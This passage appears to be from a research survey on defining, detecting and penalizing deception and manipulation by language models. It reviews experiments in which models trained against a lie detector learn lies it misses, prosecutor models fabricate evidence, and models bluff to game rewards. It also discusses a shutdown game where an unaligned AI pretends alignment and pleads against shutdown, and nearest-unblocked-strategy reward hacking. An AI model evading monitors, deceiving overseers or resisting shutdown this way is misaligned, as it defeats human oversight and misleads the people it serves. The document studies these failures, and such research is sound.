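Cundy and Gleave trained a linear probe on about 5 percent of the examples, then used it to help label the rest. They imagined cheap reviewers who prefer a convincing lie to the truth, and expensive reviewers who see the replies that the detector flags and reject the lies among them. They represented these preferences with three rewards:

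| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lie that the detector misses | 2 |
| Truthful reply | 1 |
| Lie that the detector catches | −1 |

The rewards determine how often the label favours the lie over the truthful reply. This happens about 73 percent of the time if the detector misses the lie and about 12 percent if the detector catches it. (Cundy and Gleave give the second figure as 5 percent, but their formula gives 12.) The detector affects only the labels. A reward model learns from the labels, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores.

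If the detector catches a share t of all lies, the average lie earns

2 × (1 − t) − 1 × t = 2 − 3t.

Telling the truth earns a reward of 1, so it should be the better policy whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. In practice, the detector had to catch a much larger share.

| Training method | Share of lies in the data that the detector catches | Deceptive replies after training |
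|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

GRPO is an on-policy method, so the model trains on replies it has just written. The model writes several replies to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. When the detector caught fewer than about 70 percent of lies, more than 85 percent of the trained model's replies were deceptive.

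The calculation above is wrong because it assumes that the detector catches the trained model's lies as often as it catches the lies in the dataset. Under GRPO, the model generates many replies and training makes the higher-scoring lies more common, so over time the model's lies become mostly ones that the detector misses. The earlier war-game calculation has a similar limit. If the detector catches half the bluffs, a penalty above 2 deters bluffing only if the signaller cannot learn which bluffs the detector will miss.

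DPO trains on fixed pairs of replies from the dataset, so the model gets no feedback on its own new replies. The deception rate of DPO-trained models rose gradually as the detector became less accurate, and stayed below 25 percent at realistic accuracy. However, DPO usually produces less capable models than on-policy methods.

Another influence was KL regularization, which charges the model for moving away from a reference model. The objective is

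reward − β × KL(trained model, reference model),

where the KL divergence measures how differently the two models distribute probability over possible replies. Cundy and Gleave's reference model had learned to imitate the preferred replies and seldom lied, so staying close to it meant staying mostly honest. With a detector that caught about 70 percent of lies, deception fell toward zero as they raised β. When β was below 0.05, about 90 percent of replies were lies that the detector missed. With a detector that caught about 90 percent, β made much less difference.

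This protection is only as good as the reference model, much as a shield's output depends on its reference policy. A high β also limits what the model can learn about the task. Cundy and Gleave doubt it would be practical for the most capable models, whose developers tend to use low values.

At a given level of detector accuracy, a more accurate reward model produced worse results because it learned more precisely which lies the detector misses. Better training methods may therefore require better detectors.

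The definition covers every lie in this experiment because each one contradicts the context, so the failure comes from detection errors. A more sensitive detector helps, but Cundy and Gleave's probe caught more than 99 percent of lies only when it also flagged more than 10 percent of truthful replies. Other research has also found that training against a monitor can teach a model to evade it.

Cundy and Gleave tested models with up to 8 billion parameters. In a follow-up, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 405 billion. They adjusted β during training, instead of fixing it, so that models of every size moved about equally far from their reference models. When the detector was set to catch 99 percent of lies, the share of replies that were undetected lies fell from 34 percent for the smallest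 model to 14 percent for the largest.

The trend is encouraging, but 14 percent is still high for a detector with a nominal miss rate of 1 percent. That rate applies to lies in the dataset, while training selects for lies the detector misses. Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that false alarms could rise to impractical levels when the detector had been trained on a different kind of conversation. Their method needs true labels for only a small set of examples. They note that Abdulhai and colleagues assume such labels are available throughout. Developers seldom have them for real users' conversations.

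### Setting the size of the penalty

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) penalized a wider range of behaviour. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to act as the prosecutor in games based on historical trials at London's Old Bailey. Another model played the juror and reported how likely it was to convict. Each game has a fixed set of evidence, so a judge model can check whether the prosecutor has made anything up.

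When training rewarded only the change in the juror's belief, the prosecutors became more persuasive and much less honest. Against a sceptical juror who began at a 10 percent chance of conviction, the 4B model's average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and its fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Both models also fabricated more in the house-showing task, which was not part of their training.

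Wei and colleagues then subtracted 0.3 for each kind of misaligned strategy that the judge found in a game. Four of the eleven kinds, such as false information and false promises, distort the facts, and the other seven, such as threats, are coercive. The penalty reduced the number of kinds per game by 57 percent for the 4B model and 55 percent for the 8B model, relative to the untrained models. Persuasiveness still improved, but only by 27 and 26 percent. Most of the reduction was in coercive strategies, and distortion was harder to remove.

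With a penalty of this size, a strategy is still worth using if it raises the chance of conviction by more than 30 percentage points. The penalty also counts kinds of strategy, not individual lies, so a prosecutor that has already invented one piece of evidence incurs no further penalty for inventing five more. The reported reductions also count kinds, so they would not reflect the extra fabrications.

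Some of the fabrications may not have been deception. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their fabrications matched the evidence, the models often answered yes, and they got worse at recognizing fabrications as training went on. The causal-game definition would exclude claims that a model believes, but the penalty applies to them too. Extra training made the models almost perfect at recognizing fabrications, but they used about as many misaligned strategies as before.

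A penalty of 0.3 is a guess at the right size. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) works out, in a simpler setting, when a reward will teach a model to bluff. The model has to say whether a computer program is correct. If it says the program is buggy, it must give an input that makes the program fail, which a checker can confirm. If it says the program is correct, it is rewarded without a check, so it can bluff by calling a buggy program correct and always be rewarded.

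Let b be the payment for saying "correct", r the payment for an input that exposes a bug, and p the chance that an input the model proposes will work. On a buggy program, bluffing earns b and trying to expose the bug earns p × r on average, so honesty should survive if

p × r / b > 1.

One of Bottman and Oblomkov's models found a working input 73.5 percent of the time, so the reward for exposing a bug has to be at least 1.36 times the reward for bluffing. They tested the rule on two code models, on logic puzzles with the same structure, and on mathematics problems where the model could answer "I don't know". No training run with a ratio above 1 ended in widespread bluffing.

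When the ratio was slightly below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model could improve. In one set of logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell at first in all four runs, then recovered to between 68 and 85 percent as the model got better at producing answers that passed the check. In four control runs, honest answers were rewarded at random, with the same average reward as in the first four runs at the start of training. Improving therefore brought no benefit, and all four control runs ended in bluffing. On-policy learning helped the model learn to earn its reward honestly in this case, whereas it helped Cundy and Gleave's models find lies that escaped detection.

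Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily also did harm. At a ratio of 3, the two code models recognized only 45 and 52 percent of correct programs as correct, because they had learned to report bugs that did not exist. Although these experiments used small models and answers that a program could check, they show that a developer can't simply increase the penalty for dishonesty until the dishonesty disappears, since the model may also stop giving some true answers.

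Bottman and Oblomkov also tested whether the bluffing models still represented the correct answers. On the easier logic puzzles, a linear probe they had fitted before training could still recover the right answer from the model after its honesty had fallen sharply, so the bluffs were probably not honest mistakes.

### Training toward an honest answer

A penalty makes deceptive replies less likely but does not specify what the model should say instead. Honesty training can teach the model what to say, though results in 2026 varied widely. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) studies agents whose business goals conflict with honesty toward customers. One model's deception rate fell from 21 percent to 17 or 18 percent after honesty training, but the uncertainty was large enough that the training may have had no effect or even increased deception.

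Tang and Khanna (2026) got a much larger effect in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* by using each model's own honest answers. They asked two 32-billion-parameter models the same questions with and without pressure to deceive, such as an instruction to please a user who had stated a wrong answer. They kept the cases where a model told the truth without the pressure but asserted something false with it. This filter is closer to the causal-game definition than a count of falsehoods is, because it selects statements that the model apparently doesn't believe.

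Training the models only to avoid their deceptive replies left much of the deception in place. Training them to give the same answers under pressure that they gave without it removed almost all of the deception, but they also began to ignore the rest of the prompt. They stopped following harmless instructions about format and revealed secrets they were supposed to keep. The honest answers used in training came from prompts without the pressure, so the models learned to respond as if the context were absent.

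Tang and Khanna therefore added a short passage to the model's reasoning in which the model acknowledges the pressure and decides not to let it change the answer. They also mixed in examples of the model following legitimate instructions. On new questions, deception fell from 50–67 percent to 1.0–2.5 percent, and the models followed other instructions about as well as before.

Ten more training steps on deceptive examples could restore most of the deception, and a version that Tang and Khanna hardened against such retraining made less use of legitimate context. The method also needs questions that the model answers correctly without pressure. It suits factual claims better than the house seller's choice of what to mention, because every sentence the seller says can be true and there may be no single honest reply to copy.

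## Manipulation that the definitions do not cover

A seller who says nothing false can still get a buyer to go to a showing he doesn't want to attend. She can make him feel guilty, wear him down, or gradually change what he wants from a house. People readily call this manipulation, although it need not involve deception. Manipulation can be defined as illegitimate influence, but philosophers disagree about what makes influence illegitimate.

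### Trickery, pressure and bypassed reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) begins with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans. He has failed to persuade her with reasons and is unwilling to use force. The entry lists ten tactics he might try, including charm, exaggeration, nagging, guilt, threatening to sulk, and making Tonya doubt her judgement. Nagging, unlike exaggeration, does not work by giving her a false belief.

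Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken strictly, this definition would cover subliminal advertising, if it worked as people imagine, but none of Irving's ten tactics, because Tonya still deliberates under all of them. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed a looser definition in 2019, in which manipulation is hidden influence that the target doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. AI researchers have taken up this idea. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user.

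Defining manipulation as hidden influence leaves out cases such as a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, because the teenager hides neither the influence nor its purpose. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) makes the same point using guilt trips, and concludes that covertness is a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would include too much, such as dressing well for an interview or graphic warnings about smoking. On Massimo Renzo's more recent account, a manipulator uses a person's reasoning while undermining that person's efforts to respond to their reasons. Critics can still ask which reasons matter, since a person's moral reasons may conflict with their self-interest.

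Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. Robert Goodin argued in 1980 that it is inherently deceptive. Robert Noggle's broader version, from 1996, holds that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. A manipulator can also make someone dwell on something that matters little to their choice. On this view, deception is only one kind of trickery. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, gives Othello both false beliefs and irrational emotions. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the trickery account as the most influential but rejects it.

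A third group of accounts describes manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a patient who isn't convinced he should take a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. The patient believes nothing false, and the doctor has made her feelings clear. Most philosophers who discuss pressure think it is only one form of manipulation. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition, for example, covers both deception and playing on a person's supposed weakness. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that no set of conditions captures every case, and that manipulation has no sharp boundary.

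A definition that requires a false belief therefore covers part of what the trickery accounts describe, and no case of pure pressure.

Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need not intend to mislead anyone. It is enough to want the other person to do something and to be reckless about how one brings it about. The causal-game definition similarly requires the signaller to intend the target's decision but not the target's false belief. A sales algorithm that tries out messages and keeps whichever sells most could meet that condition without planning to mislead.

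### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe four features that existing definitions of manipulation draw on. They find difficulties with each and do not settle on a definition.

The first is incentive, which a system has if influencing people would increase its reward in training. An incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A language model may learn manipulative habits without one, by imitating novels and internet text, and a system that has one may never discover the manipulation that would increase its reward.

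Under one definition, a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. Researchers don't agree on how to measure this. But if a definition of manipulation leaves intent out, a system that tried a harmful tactic once while exploring at random would count as manipulative.

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness, meaning that the person is to some degree unaware of how the system is trying to change them. They class influence that people know about as persuasion if people accept it and coercion if they don't. That would make a guilt trip coercion. But the paper also describes coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable choice, and a buyer who feels guilty can still choose not to buy, so guilt trips don't fit comfortably in either category.

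One proposal is that an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. Applying this definition requires judging what would have happened otherwise and whether the action made things worse. Designers face the same judgement when they choose a baseline for a delicate state. Some influence is also questionable even when it is beneficial. Making consent the default on organ donation forms greatly increases registrations, largely because people don't bother to change it.

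The causal-game definition of deception requires intent, whereas the 2022 deception incentive requires only an incentive. Cundy and Gleave's definition, under which a reply is deceptive if the context contradicts it, requires neither. Belief misalignment also requires neither, although it captures one kind of harm. None of these four criteria directly tests for covertness.

### Six cases under four definitions

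Suppose a buyer will come to a showing only if he thinks the house has a backyard. Nine in ten similar houses have one, so it makes sense for him to come unless the seller tells him this one doesn't. The seller knows this house has no backyard, and she gains if he comes.

In the first case, he asks about a backyard and she truthfully replies that the children next door play outside all summer. In the second, he already assumes there is a backyard, and she talks only about the garage. In the third, she answers with pages of boundary measurements that he can't follow.

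In the fourth case, the buyer has seen the plans and knows there is no backyard, but comes because the seller tells him how let down she would feel if he didn't. The fifth case is a recommender that hooks a user on addictive videos, although the user knows what they are. In the last case, a seller who once knew there was no backyard now believes there is one and says so.

| Case | Causal-game deception (2023) | Deception incentive (2022) | Contradiction of the context | Belief misalignment |
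|---|---|---|---|---|
| True but misleading statement | Yes: he acts on a falsehood she doesn't believe | Yes: he would stay home if he could see the plot | No: the statement is true | Yes, if the false belief is new |
| Silence about an existing false belief | Yes: she needn't have caused the belief | Yes: telling him would change his decision | No: she says nothing about it | No: the score is zero |
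| Deliberate confusion | Only if he acts on a falsehood | Yes: a clear answer would change his decision | No: the measurements are accurate | Only if a true belief becomes false |
| Emotional pressure on an informed person | No: he believes nothing false | No: he already sees the truth | No | No: the score is zero |
| Changing what someone wants | No: the user believes nothing false | No: there is nothing to reveal | No | No: the score is zero |
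| Speaker who believes the falsehood | No: she believes it too | Yes, if she could have reported the truth | Yes, if the context records the truth | Yes, if the false belief is new |

The two causal definitions cover evasions that a fact-checker would miss. In the first two cases, the buyer comes as though he had seen a backyard, and he would have stayed home if he had seen that there was none. The seller intends his visit, because telling him the truth would serve her just as well if he were certain to come anyway. The definition applies regardless of where his false belief came from, but it doesn't cover silence about a fact that wouldn't change his decision.

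The 2022 definition gives the same verdicts, but it assumes that the buyer responds as well as he can to the seller's policy. It therefore covers a buyer who takes a reasonable risk and loses, but not one who trusts a seller he has every reason to distrust.

Belief misalignment, by contrast, gives silence a score of zero because it subtracts the errors the buyer started with. In Abdulhai and colleagues' formal model, a speaker can omit a feature, but the omission doesn't change the listener's belief about it. They note that some philosophers count letting a person continue in a false belief as deception, a view they trace to Chisholm and Feehan (1977). Their measure doesn't reflect that view. It would also give zero for the misleading remark about the neighbours' children if the buyer had already assumed there was a backyard.

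The definition of deception as contradicting the context is the narrowest of the four. In Cundy and Gleave's example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive reply to the chief financial officer also correctly mentions that usage is up 12 percent. A model that gave only that figure would contradict nothing in its instructions, but the executive might well conclude that there had been no incident.

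The definition also excludes some fabrications. *Trilemma* (2026) studies AI agents that act for employees whose goals can conflict with honesty. One agent claimed that an employee, Alice, knew about a platform review from preparing for a steering group. No such preparation had taken place, and Alice had written that she had "never been near" that side of the platform. Another agent claimed that Carol's recent quarterly review had discussed platform assessment in depth. The review was real, but nothing in the record suggested that it had covered the subject. Alice's own words contradict the first claim, but the second only adds to the record, so the definition would probably not count it as deception.

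*Trilemma* counts false claims separately from misdirection. With an explicit instruction to be honest, 28 agents made false claims and 38 misdirected. Without it, 30 made false claims and 34 misdirected, a difference that could easily be noise. More agents misdirected than made false claims in both versions, so a check for contradictions alone could miss much of the behaviour that concerned the researchers.

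### Confusion that leaves no belief

Whether deliberate confusion counts as deception depends on what the confused person does. If the buyer gives up on the measurements and comes to the house because he assumes it has a backyard, as most houses do, he acts on a falsehood and the seller has deceived him. But confusion can also lead him to do something he would never do if he knew the truth, whatever the truth was, and this is not deception under the definitions.

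Suppose now that half of all houses have a backyard, and that the seller also sells, for 0.3, a report that tells the buyer whether this house has one. A visit is worth 1 to the buyer if the house has a backyard and −1 if it doesn't, and staying at home is worth 0. If he buys the report, he visits only if the house has a backyard.

| Buyer's choice | Backyard | No backyard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
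| Visit | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the report | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

If the seller gave him a plain answer, he would make the right choice for free and get 0.5 on average. If she buries the answer in measurements, his best option is to buy the report, which leaves him with 0.2. By confusing him on purpose, she has taken 0.3 from him. But he doesn't act as he would if he had seen a backyard, or as he would if he had seen that there was none. By the behavioural test, he therefore has no belief about the backyard, true or false. Because he has no false belief, the causal-game definition does not count this as deception, even though the seller intended him to make the decision he made.

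The 2022 definition does count it. A plain answer would have changed his decision, and if he could have seen the plot, he would have decided differently whatever she said. A definition that requires a false belief can miss someone who profits from leaving people uncertain, but one that compares a person's decision with the one they would have made if informed can cover this case.

Belief misalignment handles a confused buyer poorly because the model that estimates his beliefs must output yes or no for each feature. The score therefore depends on how the model resolves his uncertainty. If his beliefs were recorded as probabilities, the same formula would count a move from a correct belief to an even chance as half an error.

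*AI Deception*, the survey that defines deception by its effects, covers obfuscation, strategic silence and sycophancy. It also covers some reward hacking, such as when a model modifies the tests that evaluate its code. But its formal definition requires the receiver to hold a belief that conflicts with the signaller's, so it excludes pressure on an informed person.

### Pressure, fear and changed wants

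No definition in the table covers a buyer who knows the facts but comes because he feels guilty. The two causal definitions exclude this case by design, since nobody can deceive a person about something they observe.

The definitions may cover more appeals to emotion than they seem to, because few people are fully informed. Carroll and colleagues give an example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about recent crashes, all of them real. Suppose you cancel your trip. You would also have cancelled if you had learned that your flight would crash, and you would have boarded if you had learned that it would arrive safely. By the behavioural test, you believe that it will crash, even if you would put the chance at one in a thousand. If the flight is safe and the speaker doesn't believe it will crash, the speaker has deceived you under these definitions.

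The behavioural test gives the same result for a person who believes in a danger and one who is merely afraid of it. This seems wrong as an account of belief, but it means the causal-game definition covers some of what Noggle would call faulty emotion. For example, a seller who frightens a buyer with the thought that no other house will come up could be deceiving him under this definition. To detect this, the designer would have to test for beliefs about other houses, because the buyer may be right about every feature of this one.

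Manipulation that changes what people want is harder to bring under any of the definitions. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that serves addictive videos with the intention that its user watch them, which meets the first condition for causal-game deception. But the user would watch the videos whether or not they suited his taste, so his behaviour shows no belief about whether they do. The recommender influences him through his motivation, and correct information wouldn't undo that.

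The verdict would change if learning that a video was designed to be addictive would make the user stop watching, because he might well have a false belief about the video. The "no" in the table applies to people who know what is happening to them and keep watching.

### When deception and pressure mix

Persuasion often combines methods. For example, a seller can mislead a buyer about the backyard and also make him feel guilty. The 2022 definition has an unexpected gap in such cases because of how it isolates influence that works through information.

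A deception incentive requires a signalling incentive. The signaller has a signalling incentive only if she would stop gaining from influence once the target could observe the hidden variable. If she has any other way to influence an informed target, she has neither incentive, however misleading her signals are.

The shutdown game can show this. In it, the AI always helps, whether or not it is aligned, and the human never shuts it down. Suppose the AI can also plead not to be shut down. Pleading lowers the AI's payoff by 5, and a human who shuts down a pleading AI feels bad, which lowers the human's payoff by 3. When the AI is unaligned, the human's payoffs are as follows.

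| | Human leaves it on | Human shuts it down |
|---|---|---|
| AI does not plead | −1 | 1 |
| AI pleads | −1 | −2 |

In the original game, where the human can't see the AI's type, the AI still has no need to plead. An unaligned AI stays on and earns 9 by pretending to be aligned, but would earn at most 6 by acting according to its type and pleading. The AI therefore behaves as it did before pleading was possible, and the human makes the same mistake.

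If the human could see the AI's type, pretending would no longer work, and an unaligned AI would plead, because it gets 6 if the human leaves it on and −9 if the human shuts it down. Pleading would change the decision of a fully informed human. The AI therefore keeps an incentive to influence the human even when there is nothing left to signal, and the condition for a signalling incentive fails. With the option to plead available, the 2022 definition no longer finds a deception incentive, even though the AI never uses that option in the actual game and deceives the human just as it did before.

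Ward and colleagues acknowledge that influence may serve "a double purpose", and that it isn't clear how to separate the two incentives without modelling beliefs explicitly. Their definition is therefore safest to apply where the signaller can influence the target only through information, which is a strong assumption for a system that talks to people.

The 2023 definition, which does model belief, still counts the AI's pretence as deception. The human acts as though the AI were aligned and, because the AI isn't pleading, would shut it down on learning otherwise. An unaligned AI would do better to act according to its type if the human were certain to leave it on, so it pretends with the intention of getting the human to leave it on.

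A smaller gap remains when the AI both pretends to be aligned and pleads to be left on. The human would now leave it on even after learning that it was unaligned, so the decision no longer depends on the AI's type. Under the behavioural test, the human then has no belief about the type, and the pretence stops counting as deception. Similarly, a seller who lies about the backyard has not deceived the buyer under this definition if she also pressures him enough that he would have come anyway, though he might still consider himself deceived when he arrives.

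### A speaker who believes the falsehood

Under the causal-game definition, a signaller who shares the target's false belief does not count as deceptive. This is reasonable for honest mistakes, but Ward and colleagues warned in 2022 that a system might also acquire a false belief because it is useful.

The behavioural test for belief makes that excuse harder to use than it might seem. Under this test, a seller who would say there is a backyard no matter what she saw has no belief about it, however sincere she sounds, and the definition still counts her as deceiving the buyer.

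This matters for models that reason their way into a convenient conclusion. In examples from *Trilemma*, an agent first recognizes in its reasoning that a claim about an employee's suitability would be a contradiction, then ends up calling the framing truthful or defensible. The agent made the claim despite having seen the contrary evidence, so its behaviour doesn't show that it believed the claim, though someone who took the final reasoning as a record of its beliefs might call this an honest mistake. *AI Deception* also notes that it remains uncertain whether such written reasoning reveals genuine intentions.

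An agent has a better excuse for a false claim when it no longer has the evidence against it. Suppose an agent condenses its notes partway through a long task, leaves out an awkward fact, and later works only from the condensed version. If it would have reported the fact had it still been in the notes, then it believes the falsehood and doesn't deceive anyone by repeating it. A check for contradictions would also pass the claim if the original notes were no longer in the context. Belief misalignment would still register the false belief as long as the score used the true facts. There would also still be a deception incentive under the 2022 definition if the agent gained by leaving the fact out and accurate notes would have changed the target's decision.

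A definition of deception that leaves out intention can still miss a speaker who believes the falsehood they spread. The definition in *AI Deception* misses this case because it requires the two parties' beliefs to conflict, and they don't when both believe the same falsehood. The case is not purely hypothetical, since Wei and colleagues' trained prosecutors often failed to recognize their own fabrications.

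### How much a definition of deception needs to cover

One defense of these definitions is that deception is only part of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues themselves treat deception as a special case, since manipulation need not involve false beliefs. A law against fraud isn't defective for leaving out blackmail, and a definition of deception would be worse if it included guilt trips.

This is a good defence of the "no" verdicts on emotional pressure and changed wants, but not of a definition that misses something people would ordinarily call deception. A speaker can deceive by saying something true but misleading, or by not correcting a mistake they know the listener has made. The mixed-influence gap is also a fault by the 2022 definition's own standards, because adding an unused option doesn't make the AI's behaviour any less deceptive.

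Cundy and Gleave defend their narrow definition differently. They needed indisputable labels to test whether training teaches a model to evade a lie detector. If a model evades the detector on direct contradictions, that shows evasion can happen. But if a model stops contradicting its context, that is weaker evidence of honesty, since it might still mislead people with true statements.

Widening the definition to cover all manipulation creates other problems. Carroll and colleagues point out that one broad definition from earlier work might label a story that plays on emotions as harmful. Others have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulative, but that would include a program that chooses mathematics exercises to help students learn. Manipulation is also not always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured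 terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A penalty needs to distinguish these cases from the guilty buyer's, and that distinction depends partly on values that the penalty's designers may not share.

A developer could proceed without a general definition of manipulation. Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, one can identify the feature of an influence that people object to, then ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. Cass Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is enough for a legal right against some kinds of manipulation. Wei and colleagues did something similar when they penalized eleven listed strategies, including threats as well as lies. The list covers some pressure that no definition of deception would, but a tactic that nobody thought to include goes unpenalized.

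A paper's measure of manipulation can also be narrower than its definition. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* includes emotions and decisions in its definition, but it uses changes in users' beliefs to evaluate an interface that warns them about manipulation. That measure might miss a user who felt worse, or who gave in without changing their mind.

Whether a narrow definition is good enough therefore depends on what else protects the person. It can be enough for a developer who claims only to have reduced deception as defined, and who either has other safeguards against pressure or doesn't reward the model for changing people's decisions. The house seller's training has neither feature. Her reward depends on whether the buyer visits, and the deception penalty doesn't distinguish a visit she obtained through guilt from one she obtained by describing the house well.

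## The argument that penalties shift optimization to other forms of manipulation

This gap in the house seller's penalty doesn't by itself show that she will turn to guilt once lying becomes expensive. The argument that she will has four premises:

1. The objective still rewards an outcome that the agent reaches through a person's decision.
2. The penalty lowers the payoff of defined deception and of nothing else.
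3. Some means that the definition does not cover brings about the same outcome, at a cost below what the outcome is worth.
4. Training can find that means.

If all four conditions hold, the trained policy uses the means of manipulation that the penalty does not cover. Deception here is defined as in the 2023 causal-game work. The change counts as substitution only if the penalty caused it. For example, a seller who used guilt just as often before the penalty has not substituted anything.

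### Nearest unblocked strategy

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a more general version of this problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". If an agent's best option is X and its designers add a penalty that excludes X, its next-best option may be whatever most resembles X without triggering the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. The AI plans to give people heroin, so the programmers penalize that. It then considers giving them cocaine or a new drug that isn't on the banned list, or having a separate machine or paid humans administer the heroin. Eventually it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily.

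In this story, the AI behaves well for a while after some of the patches, and the next bad option appears when it becomes more capable. A developer could therefore test a deception penalty thoroughly, see no switch from deception to other forms of manipulation, and discover the switch only in a later model.

Arbital gives three conditions for the problem. The agent must choose actions for their consequences, there must be too many options for anyone to list, and the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because anyone can check that no other square works just like the centre. Chess fails the third, because a programmer can define winning exactly. The original war game is also too small for the problem to arise, because its signaller can only defend or retreat. A penalty that stops a weak signaller from bluffing leaves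 retreat as its only option, whereas a seller in conversation has far more options.

A commenter on the blog post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, which discusses the same problem, gives a real example. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko devised strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, the rules changed to block one of its strategies, and the program found a similar one.

In the comments on the Arbital page, Paul Christiano broadly accepts the reasoning but doubts its relevance. He thinks people are unlikely to build a system that maximizes a goal minus an ad hoc penalty, because the design "looks totally doomed". Researchers have since run experiments that train small language models on rewards of roughly that form. For example, Wei and colleagues penalized models acting as prosecutors for using strategies on a list.

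### A war game with a third action

The war game can show exactly when the premises lead to the conclusion. In the original game, the signaller gets a reward of 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for taking the action that suits its type. One signaller in ten is weak, and it bluffs by defending. The extension below is invented for illustration, and Sahbane and colleagues did not study it.

The signaller can also take a third action, pressure, which frightens the target so badly that it won't attack even if it knows the signaller is weak. The target believes nothing false about the danger, but fear lowers its payoff from attacking, which is otherwise at most 1, by 1.5. Pressure lowers the signaller's payoff by c and does not earn the 1 for a suitable action. The developer imposes a penalty of λ for each bluff.

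| Weak signaller's action | Target's decision | Signaller's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Defend (bluff) | No attack | 2 − λ |
| Pressure | No attack | 2 − c |
| Retreat (honest) | Attack | 1 |

Pressure beats bluffing if c is less than λ and beats honesty if c is less than 1, so it is the best action when c is below both. The limit for beating honesty is 1, even though avoiding an attack is worth 2, because a signaller that uses pressure gives up the 1 it would have earned by retreating. A strong signaller gets 3 by defending, so it gains nothing from pressure.

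Let c be 0.5. Without a penalty, the weak signaller bluffs, because 2 is more than 1.5. It goes on bluffing until λ reaches 0.5, then switches to pressure, and no larger penalty makes it honest. With a large λ, its expected utility is

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 2.85,

compared with 2.8 for honesty. If c were more than 1, the same penalty would work as intended, and the signaller would become honest once λ passed 1.

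The target never attacks under either policy, so its expected utility stays at 0.9, compared with 1 if the signaller were honest. After the switch, it can tell when the signaller is weak, but it is deterred from attacking.

The new policy passes the deception check. The weak signaller does intend the target to hold back, since honesty would earn it 3.0 instead of 2.85 if the target were certain to hold back anyway. The signaller also doesn't believe that it is strong, because it acts differently when it is. But the frightened target would hold back whether it saw that the signaller was strong or saw that it was weak. By the behavioural test, the target therefore has no belief about the signaller's strength, true or false.

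If the developer uses Sahbane and colleagues' shield instead of a penalty, a signaller that switches to pressure can then be allowed to bluff. The shield adopts any better policy that passes its check as the new reference, so a signaller that starts out honest can move to pressure, and the shield then compares bluffing with pressure. Pressure already prevents the attack, so holding the target at "no attack" leaves the payoff from pressure at 2.85, which is less than the 2.9 from bluffing. The check therefore doesn't count preventing an attack as the signaller's reason for bluffing, and the bluff passes as unintentional.

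### What reward-hacking theorems prove

The penalized reward is a stand-in for what the developer wants, and there is a formal theory of when optimizing a stand-in can go wrong. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

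where J is a policy's expected total reward. Moving from π to π′ then looks like an improvement but is not.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans each room or doesn't.

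This changes when policies can choose randomly. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60 percent of the time and never cleans anything else, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The proxy scores the first policy higher, by 0.6 to 0.5, but the owner prefers the second, by 1.5 to 0.6.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens generally. If the available policies include all small variations on some policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every available policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for all available policies. The result still holds when the available policies are limited to those that are nearly optimal under the proxy.

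When the number of policies is finite, they show that an unhackable proxy with a different ranking always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that their proof requires. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, the points must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy can only rank them correctly, reverse them or treat them as equal, so no useful proxy can rank them differently and still be unhackable.

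In the extended war game, suppose the developer objects to pressure as much as to bluffing. The true reward then subtracts 2 for either, but the proxy subtracts 2 only for bluffing.

| Policy | No penalty | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Defend if strong, pressure if weak | 2.85 | 2.85 | 2.65 |
| Honest | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

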